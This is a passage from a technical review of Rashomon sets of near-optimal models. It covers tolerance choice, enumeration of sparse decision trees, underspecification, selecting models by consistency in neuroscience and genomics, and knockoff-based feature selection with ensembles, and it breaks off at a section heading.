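A sensible tolerance is at least as large as the gap that chance alone could produce. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 5% of 1,000 validation cases. If there are two classes, exactly one classifier is right on each of those 50 cases, and the other 950 cases contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. For two equally good classifiers, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the standard error of the difference is

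$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.007,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. A smaller gap says almost nothing about which classifier is better. Even a gap of 1.4 points, two standard errors, means only that one classifier won 32 of the disputed cases and the other 18.

In general, the standard error is $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of cases on which the classifiers disagree and $n$ is the number of cases. If they disagree on 20% of 1,000 cases, the standard error doubles to 1.4 points. With 10,000 cases and 5% disagreement, it falls to 0.2 points. For other losses, the standard error is calculated from the row-by-row loss differences, as in the two-feature example.

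A tolerance of one standard error is too strict when models are compared with the best of many, because the best score is usually partly luck. Among 100 equally good classifiers, where each pair disagrees on 5% of 1,000 cases, the best will typically score about 1.25 percentage points above the average. A tolerance of one standard error (0.7 points) would then keep only about 14 of the 100, while two standard errors (1.4 points) would keep about 63.

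It also matters whether a tolerance is set relative to accuracy or to error. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, "95% of the best accuracy" allows a drop of 4.5 points, but "5% more error than the best" allows only 0.5. Apicella and colleagues used ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 points of accuracy. On one of their test sets, which has 1,000 rows, the smallest tolerance was a single case. They drew their conclusions from trends over the whole range, which is safer than relying on one threshold.

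An analyst may also choose a wider tolerance because she would give up a point of accuracy for a simpler or fairer model. The set then contains models she finds acceptable, including some that are slightly but detectably less accurate than the best one.

### What counts as a different model

When weights are continuous, there are usually infinitely many near-optimal models. In the two-feature example, every weighted average of models A and B has a loss between 1 and 1.02. These averages include infinitely many coefficient vectors but only two rankings of the features, apart from the tie in the middle.

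Neural networks make counting even harder. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights but leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer of 20 units has $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, equivalent orderings. The weights of two separately trained networks can also often be joined by a curved path of nearly constant loss, a property called mode connectivity. If the whole path stays within the tolerance, the two networks belong to one connected region, and every point on the path is another near-optimal model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, list research on such connections among earlier work on problems with many equally good solutions.

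Models along a connecting path may not share an explanation. A straight path joins models A and B, for example, but they rank the two features in opposite orders. For a study of explanations, the useful count is therefore the number of different feature rankings or feature sets among near-optimal models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) takes this approach for linear models with few features. Its algorithm finds the best coefficients for each subset of features and counts the subset once, which makes the collection finite.

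### How the count grows with the tolerance

*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of near-optimal regressions in the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated. Estimating each feature's coefficient adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected error, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ is the number of training rows. If the lowest excess risk is $R$ and a model counts as near-optimal when its excess risk is at most $(1+\epsilon)R$, a near-optimal model can have at most $n(1+\epsilon)R/\sigma^2$ features. The bound is the number of feature subsets up to that size.

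When the relevant features are strong, near-optimal models can be counted exactly. Suppose there are 200 rows, a noise variance of 1, and 30 features, five of which have large effects. Leaving out a strong feature raises the loss too much, so near-optimal models differ only in which of the 25 useless features they add, each of which raises the loss by 0.005. A tolerance of 0.005 allows 26 models, 0.01 allows 326, and 0.02 allows 15,276. All of them contain the same five strong features, so a large Rashomon set is harmless here to an analyst who looks only at the largest effects.

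### Enumerating decision trees

Real data sets have correlated features, and for them researchers have the best counts for sparse decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a row, and the leaf it ends in gives the prediction. The usual objective is

$$\text{share of training rows misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. The tolerance is a percentage of the lowest value of this objective. It therefore applies to a penalised training loss, and a tree within it could still do noticeably worse on validation data.

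In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) published the first complete enumeration of the near-optimal trees. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece. For each partial tree, it computes a lower bound on the objective of every completion, and if that bound is above the threshold, it discards them all. Rows with identical features but different labels raise this bound, because no tree can classify them all correctly. The algorithm also stores trees with the same objective value together, which saves a lot of memory.

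The sets of near-optimal trees were very large. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, $10^{12}$ trees came within 15% of the best objective when $\lambda$ was 0.005. On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found $10^8$ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones, and the other methods tested found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these alternatives were not near-optimal.

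An analyst who has the complete set of near-optimal trees can check whether any of them doesn't rely on a given feature. Xin and colleagues computed the lowest and highest importance of each feature across all near-optimal trees. In a survey about accepting coupons for a bar, how often people went to bars was the most important feature in every near-optimal tree. Retraining a few models could suggest this result but not establish it.

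TreeFARMS requires the analyst to choose a tolerance in advance, with little idea of how many trees it will admit. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, solved this problem by listing trees in order, starting with the best. At each possible split, their algorithm keeps sorted lists of left and right subtrees. It combines the best of each, then tries the next-best on either side, and can stop after any number of trees. They used it to measure the tolerance needed for sets of different sizes, with trees up to four questions deep and $\lambda = 0.01$:

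| Data set | 10 trees | 1,000 trees | 100,000 trees | 1,000,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tic-tac-toe | 1% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| spect | 0% | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| bank | 8% | 16% | 25% | 32% |
| hypothyroid | 16% | 34% | 54% | 58% |

The same tolerance can give very different numbers of trees on different data sets. A tolerance of 16% gives about ten trees on hypothyroid but more than a million on spect. On spect, each tenfold increase in the number of trees requires only two or three more percentage points of tolerance.

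Some of these trees have a split whose two leaves make the same prediction, so they predict exactly what a simpler tree with one fewer leaf would. SORTeD includes them by default. Arslan and colleagues provide an option to exclude them, but getting a given number of trees then requires a higher tolerance.

Enumerating near-optimal trees has quickly become faster. On 30 benchmark data sets with fewer than 100 yes-or-no features, SORTeD was up to two orders of magnitude faster than TreeFARMS. For sets of up to a million trees at depth four, it usually finished within a second and used less than a gigabyte of memory. At depth five, it took up to a few minutes on the hardest data sets.

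SORTeD was still slow on data with many features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needed nearly 35 hours on a data set with 472 features, while the paper's own algorithm, PRAXIS, took 35 seconds. Before exploring a split, PRAXIS quickly completes the tree with an approximate method, and it skips the split if the result exceeds the threshold. This shortcut can miss trees, but PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of the set on average across the 22 data sets where it could be compared with a complete enumeration.

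All these algorithms need yes-or-no features, so an analyst must first turn a feature like age into questions such as "over 40?". The choice of cut-offs limits which trees can appear. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduced the first algorithm to enumerate near-optimal trees over continuous features directly. The algorithm finds the exact set on many data sets and uses approximations on harder ones.

### Rankings from one tree, 100 trees and 10,000

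If a set contains a million trees, an analyst needs to know how many to examine. Arslan and colleagues tested this on 29 data sets, with 20 resampled versions of each. They used a form of leave-one-feature-out importance, scoring each feature by how much the objective values of the top trees rose when that feature was left out. They compared the feature rankings from the single best tree and from the top 100 trees with the ranking from the top 10,000.

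| Agreement with the top 10,000 trees | Best tree alone | Top 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 overlap in the top five features | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 |
| Rank correlation of at least 0.7 over all features | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

They call the overlap measure a Jaccard index, but the printed values appear to be the share of the top five features in common, so 0.8 probably means four out of five. The rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. On credit-risk data from FICO, the correlation rose from 0.13 for the best tree to 0.79 for the top 100.

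The best tree alone therefore usually identified most of the leading features but ranked the full list poorly. This is partly because of ties. Removing a feature that the best tree doesn't use leaves the tree's objective unchanged, so the feature scores exactly zero. A tree of depth four has at most 15 splits, so on a data set with 57 features, at least 42 tie at zero. A larger set of trees can separate these features, and much of the gain in rank correlation may come from breaking these ties rather than from correcting wrong rankings.

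The experiment is also limited by its reference point, the top 10,000 trees, which include the best tree and the top 100. High agreement with this larger set shows that an analyst can save computing time by stopping at 100 trees, but it doesn't show that either ranking identifies the features that drive the outcome.

### Models that diverge under stress tests

Near-optimal models can also differ in ways that matter in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where predicting well conflicts with the intended use. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so any model with the lowest possible loss would use them, whatever its random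 seed. When a procedure is underspecified, one of the best predictors may have the right structure, but nothing in the procedure selects it over the others.

To detect this, they retrained the same system with different seeds or other arbitrary choices, confirmed that held-out performance stayed the same, and then ran stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different characteristics. Others used data that differed from the training data in a known way, such as noisy images. A third type changed an aspect of the input that shouldn't affect the output and checked whether the output changed.

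D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they studied, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models that were nearly indistinguishable on held-out data performed differently on stress tests. If all the models had failed equally, the cause could have been a mismatch between the training data and the new conditions, but that mismatch alone would not explain why they differed.

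This evidence doesn't depend on SHAP, gradients or any other importance measure, so noise in those measures can't be the only reason near-optimal models differ. Stress tests can also help an analyst choose between models with the same validation loss. But they cover only the behaviours she thinks to test, and passing them doesn't prove that a model has found the right mechanism.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes how later researchers applied the same approach to other tasks in medicine and language. It also mentions that Hinns and colleagues compare the attributions of models from the same training procedure to look for underspecification.

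### What makes the set large or small

Semenova and colleagues showed in 2023, as summarised by Apicella and colleagues, that noise in the outcome tends to enlarge the Rashomon set. When the tolerance is a percentage of the best model's loss, part of this effect is arithmetic, because the same percentage of a higher loss is a larger margin. A 5% tolerance allows 1.5 extra errors per 100 cases if the best model makes 30 errors, but only 0.1 if it makes two. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish this noise from the uncertainty due to a finite sample, which more or better data can reduce.

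More data don't necessarily shrink the set of near-optimal models at a fixed tolerance. In the example with 30 uncorrelated features, raising the number of rows from 200 to 1,000 reduces the loss added by a useless feature from 0.005 to 0.001. About 7 million regressions then fall within a tolerance of 0.01, instead of 326, although the useless features in them have smaller coefficients. With a larger sample, however, the analyst can measure losses more precisely and justify a smaller tolerance.

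How many training runs produce near-optimal models also depends on the model class. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compares two kinds of model for explaining actions in traffic scenes. All 100 gradient-boosted tree models reached 95% of the best validation score, but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks did. Neither experiment searched its whole model class, so these counts show how much performance varied between training runs, not which class contains more good models.

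Apicella and colleagues also found that a larger pool of near-optimal models doesn't necessarily disagree more. On tabular data, varying the initial weights spread the networks' accuracies more widely than varying data order or dropout did, so fewer networks fell within a given distance of the best. Those few still disagreed more, both in their predictions and in their top-ranked features. On image data, the differences in feature rankings were smaller, and increasing the allowed distance hardly changed the agreement. The image and tabular experiments used different architectures, so the contrast could come from either the data or the architecture.

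### What remains uncountable in deep networks

No one can yet list all the near-optimal models of a deep network. Apicella and colleagues describe their pools as covering only the part of the Rashomon set that their training procedures reach. A hundred runs are enough for a fairly good estimate of the share of runs that end within the tolerance. When Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools, the typical standard deviation of that share was about 3 percentage points with 100 networks and about 10 points with 10 networks.

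But that share doesn't account for solutions that the training procedure never finds. For decision trees, complete enumeration showed how much sampling had missed. No such check exists for deep networks. If 100 retrained networks agree, the training procedure tends to give the same explanation, but other networks with equally low loss could still give a different one.

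## Choosing one model by the consistency of its features

A scientist with many near-optimal models usually still wants a single one to interpret and publish. She can keep the models with low validation loss, then choose among them by a second criterion, such as whether a model's features reappear when she fits the same kind of model to other data. Researchers have tried this on recordings of neurons and on networks trained on DNA sequences. In both fields, they could check the chosen model against simulated data with a known answer.

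### A model whose shape is the explanation

Neurons fire brief electrical pulses called spikes, and neuroscientists fit models to their timing to learn what drives the spikes. Genkin and Engel tested whether the model that best predicts such data also has the right mechanism (*Beyond generalization*, 2019; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020). Their model can take almost any shape, yet a reader can see directly what it implies. Like the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues, their comparison doesn't depend on any importance score.

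The model assumes that a neuron's firing rate depends on a hidden state $x(t)$, which moves like a ball on uneven ground while random kicks push it about:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -D\,\frac{d\Phi}{dx} + \sqrt{2D}\;\xi(t).$$

The potential $\Phi(x)$ is the height of the ground, and $D$ sets the strength of the random noise $\xi(t)$. The neuron fires at random with a rate $f(x)$ that depends on the state $x$, and an experimenter sees only the spikes.

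The shape of $\Phi$ is the explanation. A valley is a state that activity keeps returning to, so a landscape with one valley describes activity that fluctuates around a single level, and a landscape with two valleys describes activity that switches between two levels. In the main simulations, Genkin and Engel supplied the true $D$ and $f$ and inferred only $\Phi$.

They fitted the landscape by gradient descent. Each iteration changes the landscape slightly to make the observed spikes more probable, and each resulting landscape counts as a candidate model.

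### Many landscapes with nearly the same likelihood

At some intermediate iterations, the fitted landscape closely matched the true one. Later iterations added bumps and valleys that the true landscape lacked. When Genkin and Engel drew fresh simulated spikes at every iteration, which imitates unlimited data, the procedure reliably recovered the true landscape. The false features therefore came mainly from fitting the noise in a finite sample.

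The validated likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to held-out spikes) rose quickly and then levelled off on a long plateau, without the drop that an analyst would hope to see once false features appear. Models along the plateau predicted new data almost equally well, although their landscapes differed. Even the overfitted models generated artificial spike trains whose basic statistics were almost indistinguishable from those of the true model.

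A short calculation suggests why. Once the system has settled, the share of time it spends near a state $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\Phi(x)}$. A false dip of depth 0.1 raises that share by only about 10%, and the randomness of the spikes can easily hide a change that small. Where $\Phi$ is high, the data constrain it even less, because the system is seldom there.

Genkin and Engel then generated many data sets from the same true landscape and picked the model that validated best on each. On some data sets the chosen model closely matched the truth, and on others it had false features. The cause is over-fitting in model selection, which Cawley and Talbot had described for classifiers. False features became less frequent with more data but were still a substantial problem with realistic amounts of experimental data. Common forms of regularisation, which penalise complicated models, didn't solve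 the problem. Genkin and Engel saw similar plateaus in artificial neural networks, where it is much harder to check the features against a known truth.

### Comparing two halves of the data

Their remedy relies on the fact that true features are the same in every sample, while noise differs. Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, extended the method to recordings in which activity starts in a particular state and ends with a decision. In that version it works as follows:

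1. Split the trials into two halves with no trials in common.
2. Fit each half separately and keep the model from every iteration.
3. Compute the complexity of each model.
4. Pair models of equal complexity from the two halves and measure how much they differ.
5. Find the highest complexity at which the difference is still below a threshold, and keep that pair.

The third step is necessary because the same feature appears at different iterations in different samples. If two runs were compared at iteration 500, one landscape could already have its second valley while the other doesn't yet.

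Complexity measures how far the model's trajectories depart from aimless drifting on flat ground. For trials that end when the state reaches a boundary, it is

$$\mathcal{M} = \int p_0 \ln\frac{p_0}{p_0^R}\,dx \;+\; \frac{D}{4}\int_0^\infty\!\!\int \left(\frac{d\Phi}{dx}\right)^2 p(x,t)\,dx\,dt,$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $p_0^R$ is a uniform one, and $p(x,t)$ is the density of states at time $t$. The second term is the squared slope of the landscape, weighted by how much time the trajectories spend at each place. Flat ground with a uniform start has a complexity of zero.

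As complexity rises, the models fitted to the two halves have nearly the same landscape until a certain point, after which the landscapes diverge sharply because each model is fitting the noise in its own half. On simulated decisions, Genkin, Hughes and Engel found that the models chosen just before this point agreed well with the truth. This held for both a landscape with a steady slope, in which a decision builds up gradually, and one with two barriers, in which activity jumps to a choice.

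The last step returns two landscapes, which they averaged into one. They also resampled the trials ten times and repeated the whole procedure each time, which gave 20 landscapes and a range of uncertainty at each point. So even this way of choosing a single model ends by averaging a small number of landscapes.

### From visual cortex to decisions

Genkin and Engel also applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity alternates irregularly between vigorous and faint firing. Earlier researchers had fitted one model with abrupt switches and another with smooth fluctuations. Both models could identify the vigorous and faint episodes, so researchers could not tell from either fit whether the activity fluctuates around one level or switches between two.

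The landscapes with the best validation loss from the full data and each half were inconsistent with one another. The landscapes chosen by consistency agreed and had two valleys, which supports switching. Fits to other recording channels gave similar shapes. The channels record largely synchronous activity, so their agreement is good evidence that the result is repeatable. It is weaker evidence that the result is correct, because every fit assumed the same form of model.

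Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) used the method on a larger scale in a later study of decision-making, *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, and recorded how often it failed. They fitted models to 216 neurons and neuronal clusters in two monkeys that were judging the main colour of a checkerboard. They set the threshold for disagreement between halves at 0.0015, a value at which the chosen models reliably matched the truth in simulations.

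The procedure gave a usable model for 184 of the 216. Of the other 32, 31 were underfitted. In ten of these, the landscapes from the two halves sloped towards opposite choices, so they diverged early and the procedure stopped before finding all the consistent features. The remaining model was overfitted, as were two of the 30 models fitted to groups of neurons. The overfitted models implied firing rates of hundreds of spikes per second and reaction times of about 10 milliseconds, compared with roughly 500 in the data. Their likelihoods on training and validation data were similar, so ordinary validation would not have detected the overfitting. The consistency test had not detected it either, but the researchers recognised it because the implied values were biologically implausible.

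Of the 184 usable models, 168 had the same basic shape in all four experimental conditions, with a slope towards the correct choice and a single barrier in the way of the wrong one. The researchers also checked their modelling framework on recordings in which experimenters had established the true dynamics by controlling neurons with light.

### Attribution maps for DNA

Genomic networks are much harder to interpret than a one-dimensional landscape. A typical network takes a DNA sequence and predicts some activity, such as whether proteins bind to it. Proteins often recognise short patterns called motifs. To find these motifs, biologists compute an attribution map, which scores every position in the sequence.

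*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) addresses how these maps differ among networks that predict equally well. A flexible network can fit noise without predicting new sequences any worse, but fitting noise changes the slopes of the network's function. Gradient scores measure those slopes, so positions that don't matter get high scores.

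The way networks encode DNA adds another flat direction. Each position has four inputs, one per letter. The input for the letter present is 1, and the other three are 0. If all four slopes rise by the same amount, adjusting the network's constant term can keep every prediction on real DNA the same. For one of their measures, Majdandzic and colleagues removed this arbitrary shift by correcting the scores to sum to zero at each position.

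They proposed two measures of consistency. Both use the top 10% of positions in each map and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

- The word measure counts the six-letter sequences at high-scoring positions and compares their frequencies with those in the whole test set. If the network has picked out motifs, a few of the 4,096 possible words become much more common.
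- The direction measure averages the scores over three neighbouring positions. Because the four scores sum to zero, three numbers describe each average, so it is a point in three-dimensional space. The measure records the direction of each point and compares the resulting distribution with a blurred copy of itself. Recurring motifs produce tight clusters, which blurring changes a lot.

Neither measure requires knowing the true motifs. Both compare one network's maps across many sequences, so a high score doesn't show that a retrained network would give the same maps.

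To test the measures, Majdandzic and colleagues simulated 20,000 sequences with motifs at known positions, trained 390 networks, and kept the 327 that predicted well enough. For each network, they divided the average score at true motif positions by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This signal-to-noise ratio directly measures correctness. It varied widely among the networks and was unrelated to predictive performance, but both consistency measures tended to be higher in networks with a higher ratio.

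Their averages for 26 network designs show that this depends on the kind of network. Half the designs use an exponential function in the first layer, which earlier research had linked to clearer maps, and the other half use rectified linear units. The table gives correlations with the signal-to-noise ratio across the design averages.

| Designs | Predictive performance | Word measure | Direction measure |
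|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 13 exponential | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 13 rectified linear | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The direction measure does well overall partly because it separates the two kinds of first layer. Among the rectified linear designs, it is almost uninformative, while the word measure works well and predictive performance is nearly as good a guide as the word measure. Each group has only 13 designs, so these correlations are rough.

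Choosing the top scorer on the word measure or the direction measure would not have found the best maps either. Two designs tied for the highest predictive score, 0.983 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One ranked first on the word measure and had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.57, and the other ranked first on the direction measure and had a ratio of 1.78. Another design scored 0.981 for prediction and had a ratio of 2.98. The measures seem better suited to ruling out poor networks than to picking the best one, and Majdandzic and colleagues recommend the word measure mainly as a quick first filter.

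They also compared 26 existing networks that predict chromatin accessibility, meaning how open the DNA is to proteins, in 15 human cell lines. The best predictors didn't have the most consistent maps. Among networks of one type, the best predictor's output had a correlation of 0.686 with the measurements and a direction score of 0.257. A simpler network had a correlation of 0.605 and a direction score of 0.494. Choosing the second network would therefore mean giving up accuracy for consistency, not just breaking a tie between equally accurate models. Known motifs looked clearer in the more consistent maps, but nobody knew the full set of true motifs, so they had to judge this by eye.

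A network can also score well by finding a few motifs reliably and missing the rest. Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a measure of diversity.

### Penalising features that prediction doesn't need

A different criterion is that a model should have no superfluous parts. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, simulated neural activity from a system that cycles through four hidden states. They trained 400 models, with 4 to 15 states each, to predict the activity of some neurons from that of others, and all 400 predicted well. The true states could be recovered from almost any of them, but many models also had extra states and transitions that the true system lacked. Predictive performance was of little use in identifying which models had these extras.

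Their test keeps the hidden states fixed and estimates, from only a few trials, how those states relate to a new group of neurons. Suppose the true system stays in one state for two time steps. A good model pools both steps, so $k$ trials provide $2k$ observations for estimating each neuron's firing probability. A model that wrongly uses a separate state for each step has only $k$ observations per state. The expected penalty for estimation error is about $1/(2k)$ for the good model and $1/k$ for the other. With many trials both penalties vanish, so standard tests don't reveal the difference.

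Among simulated models whose predictive scores were at most 0.001 below the true model's, those with fewer unnecessary states did better on this test. The analyst has to choose $k$ to suit the data, because too many trials hide the difference and too few make the scores noisy.

For real recordings, Dabholkar and Barak used a second test, cross-decoding. They trained a population of models and tried to reconstruct each model's hidden states from those of every other model. If all good predictors contain the true states and each adds its own false ones, the best model is the one whose states can be reconstructed most accurately from the others. In simulations, cross-decoding tracked the truth more closely than the few-trial test did. On recordings from monkeys in a maze task, the two tests tended to favour the same models, while ordinary predictive scores didn't correlate with cross-decoding.

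### Consistent errors, and the comparison with ensembles

Like stability selection, all these methods can fail when every fit makes the same error. For example, Genkin, Hughes and Engel simulated decisions on a landscape with a steady slope, ending each trial as soon as the state reached a boundary. They then fitted a model that left out this stopping rule. The fitted landscape had the correct slope but also a large false barrier near one boundary, and under the incomplete model it had a higher likelihood than the true landscape. Fits to both halves of the data would contain the same barrier, so comparing them wouldn't expose the error. Barriers distinguish sudden jumps from gradual decisions, so a scientist trying to tell which occurred could reach the wrong conclusion.

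An ensemble has the same weakness. When errors differ between fits, averaging shrinks a false feature that appears in one model out of ten to about a tenth of its size, while selection by consistency tries to find a model without it. Selection also yields one model with a definite mechanism, which a scientist can simulate, criticise and test in an experiment.

In exchange, she needs a measure of complexity or consistency that suits her kind of model. Genkin and Engel could derive one for their landscapes but considered finding one for neural networks an open problem. Splitting the data also leaves each fit with half the trials, so the fits may miss features that are real but weak. An ensemble doesn't need a measure of complexity or consistency, and it can train every member on all the data. Selection doesn't always save computation either, since cross-decoding requires training a population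 of models before choosing one.

A third option is to train one network to imitate an ensemble. In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation* (2026), Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues trained single networks to reproduce the average prediction of ten networks and the spread among the ten predictions. The attribution maps of these networks varied less between random starts than those of ordinary networks, and they were closer to the ensemble's average map. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the average map best reflects the biology, so their comparison doesn't test whether the maps are correct.

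Planting known features in real data is one way to test both. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from the genotypes of about 300,000 people, after adding artificial genetic variants with known effects. Their benchmark separately scores how many of the planted variants an attribution method finds, how well it avoids false ones, and how stable its results are.

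## The best model against averages over many, where the true features are known

Researchers who build the true features into their data can count how many an explanation finds. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, did this on a large scale and found that an average over many networks recovers somewhat more of the true features than the model with the best validation score. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested a different kind of score and also found that averaging helps, although most of their single models already gave acceptable explanations.

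### Knockoffs, power and false discoveries

An analyst who selects features can miss true ones or pick false ones. Power is the expected share of the true features that she selects. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of her selected features that are false:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of false features selected}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of features selected})}\right].$$

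She could reach a power of 1 by selecting everything, so a fair comparison holds every method to the same limit on the FDR.

Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, let her set such a limit in advance. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that serves as a decoy. She generates it without looking at the outcome, so it can't add any information about the outcome. Swapping it with the original must also leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. A shuffled column would usually fail this test, because shuffling destroys the feature's correlations with the other features.

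*Panning for Gold* (2016) sets out the general method. It defines a feature as null, or irrelevant, if the outcome is independent of it given all the other features. In the example with two nearly identical features, $x_2$ is null because it adds nothing to what $x_1$ already provides. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for each of the $p$ features.
2. Train a model on all $2p$ columns.
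3. Compute an importance score $Z_j$ for each feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff, and take the difference $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $T > 0$ for which
$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -T\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge T\}} \le q,$$
where $q$ is the highest FDR the analyst will accept.
5. Select the features with $W_j \ge T$.

A null feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below $-T$ therefore estimates how many null features lie at or above $T$. If 20 features lie above the threshold and three lie below its negative, the ratio is $(1+3)/20 = 0.2$, and an analyst with $q = 0.2$ can select all 20. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the outcome, but it assumes the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features, which is rarely true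 of real data.

Knockoffs lose power when features are strongly correlated. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, the simplest construction produces knockoffs that have a correlation of 0.98 with their originals, so $x_1$ is hard to distinguish from its own knockoff. These are the same features on which near-optimal models tend to disagree.

### Why averaging scores keeps the guarantee

An analyst can use almost any method to compute the scores. The one fundamental rule in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) is that the method must treat originals and knockoffs equally. The analyst can choose a penalty by cross-validation, because swapping a feature with its knockoff doesn't change the choice.

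Averaging scores over many models satisfies the same rule, as long as all the models use the same set of knockoffs. Swapping a feature with its knockoff swaps their scores in every model and therefore in the average, so $W_j$ changes sign as it should. The analyst must also choose the models by a criterion that doesn't depend on which columns are knockoffs, such as validation loss. Picking the epoch with the most selected features would break the guarantee, because that count depends on which columns are knockoffs. Zou and Tian (2026) prove the result in *GRIP2* for a score that averages over many penalty settings.

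Combining lists of selected features is riskier than averaging scores. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, train a network many times and choose features by how often the runs select them, much as stability selection does. But a limit on the FDR of each run doesn't necessarily hold for the features chosen this way. Suppose every run selects the same false feature and four true ones drawn at random from a hundred true features. Each run has an FDR of 20%, but the false feature is the only one selected in a majority of runs.

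The knockoffs are random, so generating a new set can also change the selection. Ren and Barber's *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) deals with this by turning each run's result into e-values, which are evidence scores with a known limit on their expected size for null features. Averages of e-values obey the same limit, so the guarantee still holds. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that this averaging makes the selection more conservative, which reduces power.

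### A simulation with 90,000 models per data set

Gyawali and colleagues used one set of knockoffs for each simulated data set and a target FDR of 0.2. Each data set had 1,000 rows and 500 features, which were correlated because they all depended on the same three hidden factors. The outcome was a linear function of 25 of the features plus noise, and each of the 25 had a coefficient of either $A$ or $-A$. The researchers used five values of this amplitude $A$, from 10 to 30, and simulated 100 data sets (replicates) for each.

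On every data set, the researchers trained networks at three depths and 100 penalty strengths, for 300 epochs each. Saving the model after every epoch gave $3 \times 100 \times 300 = 90{,}000$ models from only 300 training runs. They measured each model's loss by five-fold cross-validation, then retrained on all the rows to compute importance scores.

They compared the best validated model with three averages of the scores:

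- the plain average over all models
- the average over the 500 models with the lowest cross-validation loss
- the average over 500 models that they drew at random, with a higher chance for models with high statistical leverage.

Leverage measures how unusual one row of a table is compared with the others. Here each row $z_i$ holds one model's importance scores, and $Z$ is the whole table. The leverage of model $i$ is

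$$h_i = z_i^\top (Z^\top Z)^{-1} z_i.$$

Suppose three models have two scores each, giving the rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The leverages are ½, ½ and 1, so the model whose scores differ from the other two is twice as likely to be drawn as either of them. Drawing by leverage therefore picks models with unusual explanations more often, whatever their loss.

The results for an amplitude of 20 were as follows. The last two columns follow from the reported power.

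| | Power | True features found, out of 25 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best validated model | 0.527 | 13.2 | 0% |
| Average of 500 with lowest loss | 0.559 | 14.0 | 36% |
| Average of 500 drawn by leverage | 0.600 | 15.0 | 83% |
| Best model in hindsight | 0.615 | 15.4 | 100% |

The best model in hindsight has the highest power of all 90,000, but an analyst couldn't identify it without knowing the true features. Luck probably accounts for part of its lead, since it was picked from so many. The whole gap is only about two features, and the two averages recovered 0.8 and 1.8 more true features than the best validated model. Gyawali and colleagues also report higher power for their averages across the five amplitudes, with the FDR under control. The evidence that the lowest loss doesn't identify the best explanation is therefore good, but relying on the lowest loss did only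 modest harm here.

The average of the 500 models with the lowest loss may have gained less because those models resembled each other. A few good runs could have supplied most of them. Drawing by leverage probably brought in models from more runs and settings. Comparing the leverage draw with a purely random draw from the better models would show whether leverage itself helped.

The best validated network is also a weak benchmark for this problem, since the true formula is linear. If the noise in the outcome has a variance of 1, like the other noise terms in the simulation, ordinary linear regression would estimate each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.045. The true coefficients are at least 10, so linear regression would easily find all 25 features, while the best validated network missed almost half of them. Averaging improved the explanations of these networks in the experiment,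 but an analyst with such data would do better to change the type of model.

Gyawali and colleagues tested stability separately. For each amplitude, they took one data set and one setting and trained the network from five random starts. With all three averages, the selected sets overlapped more between runs than with the best validated model. The selections varied most when the signal was weak.

### Stability on images

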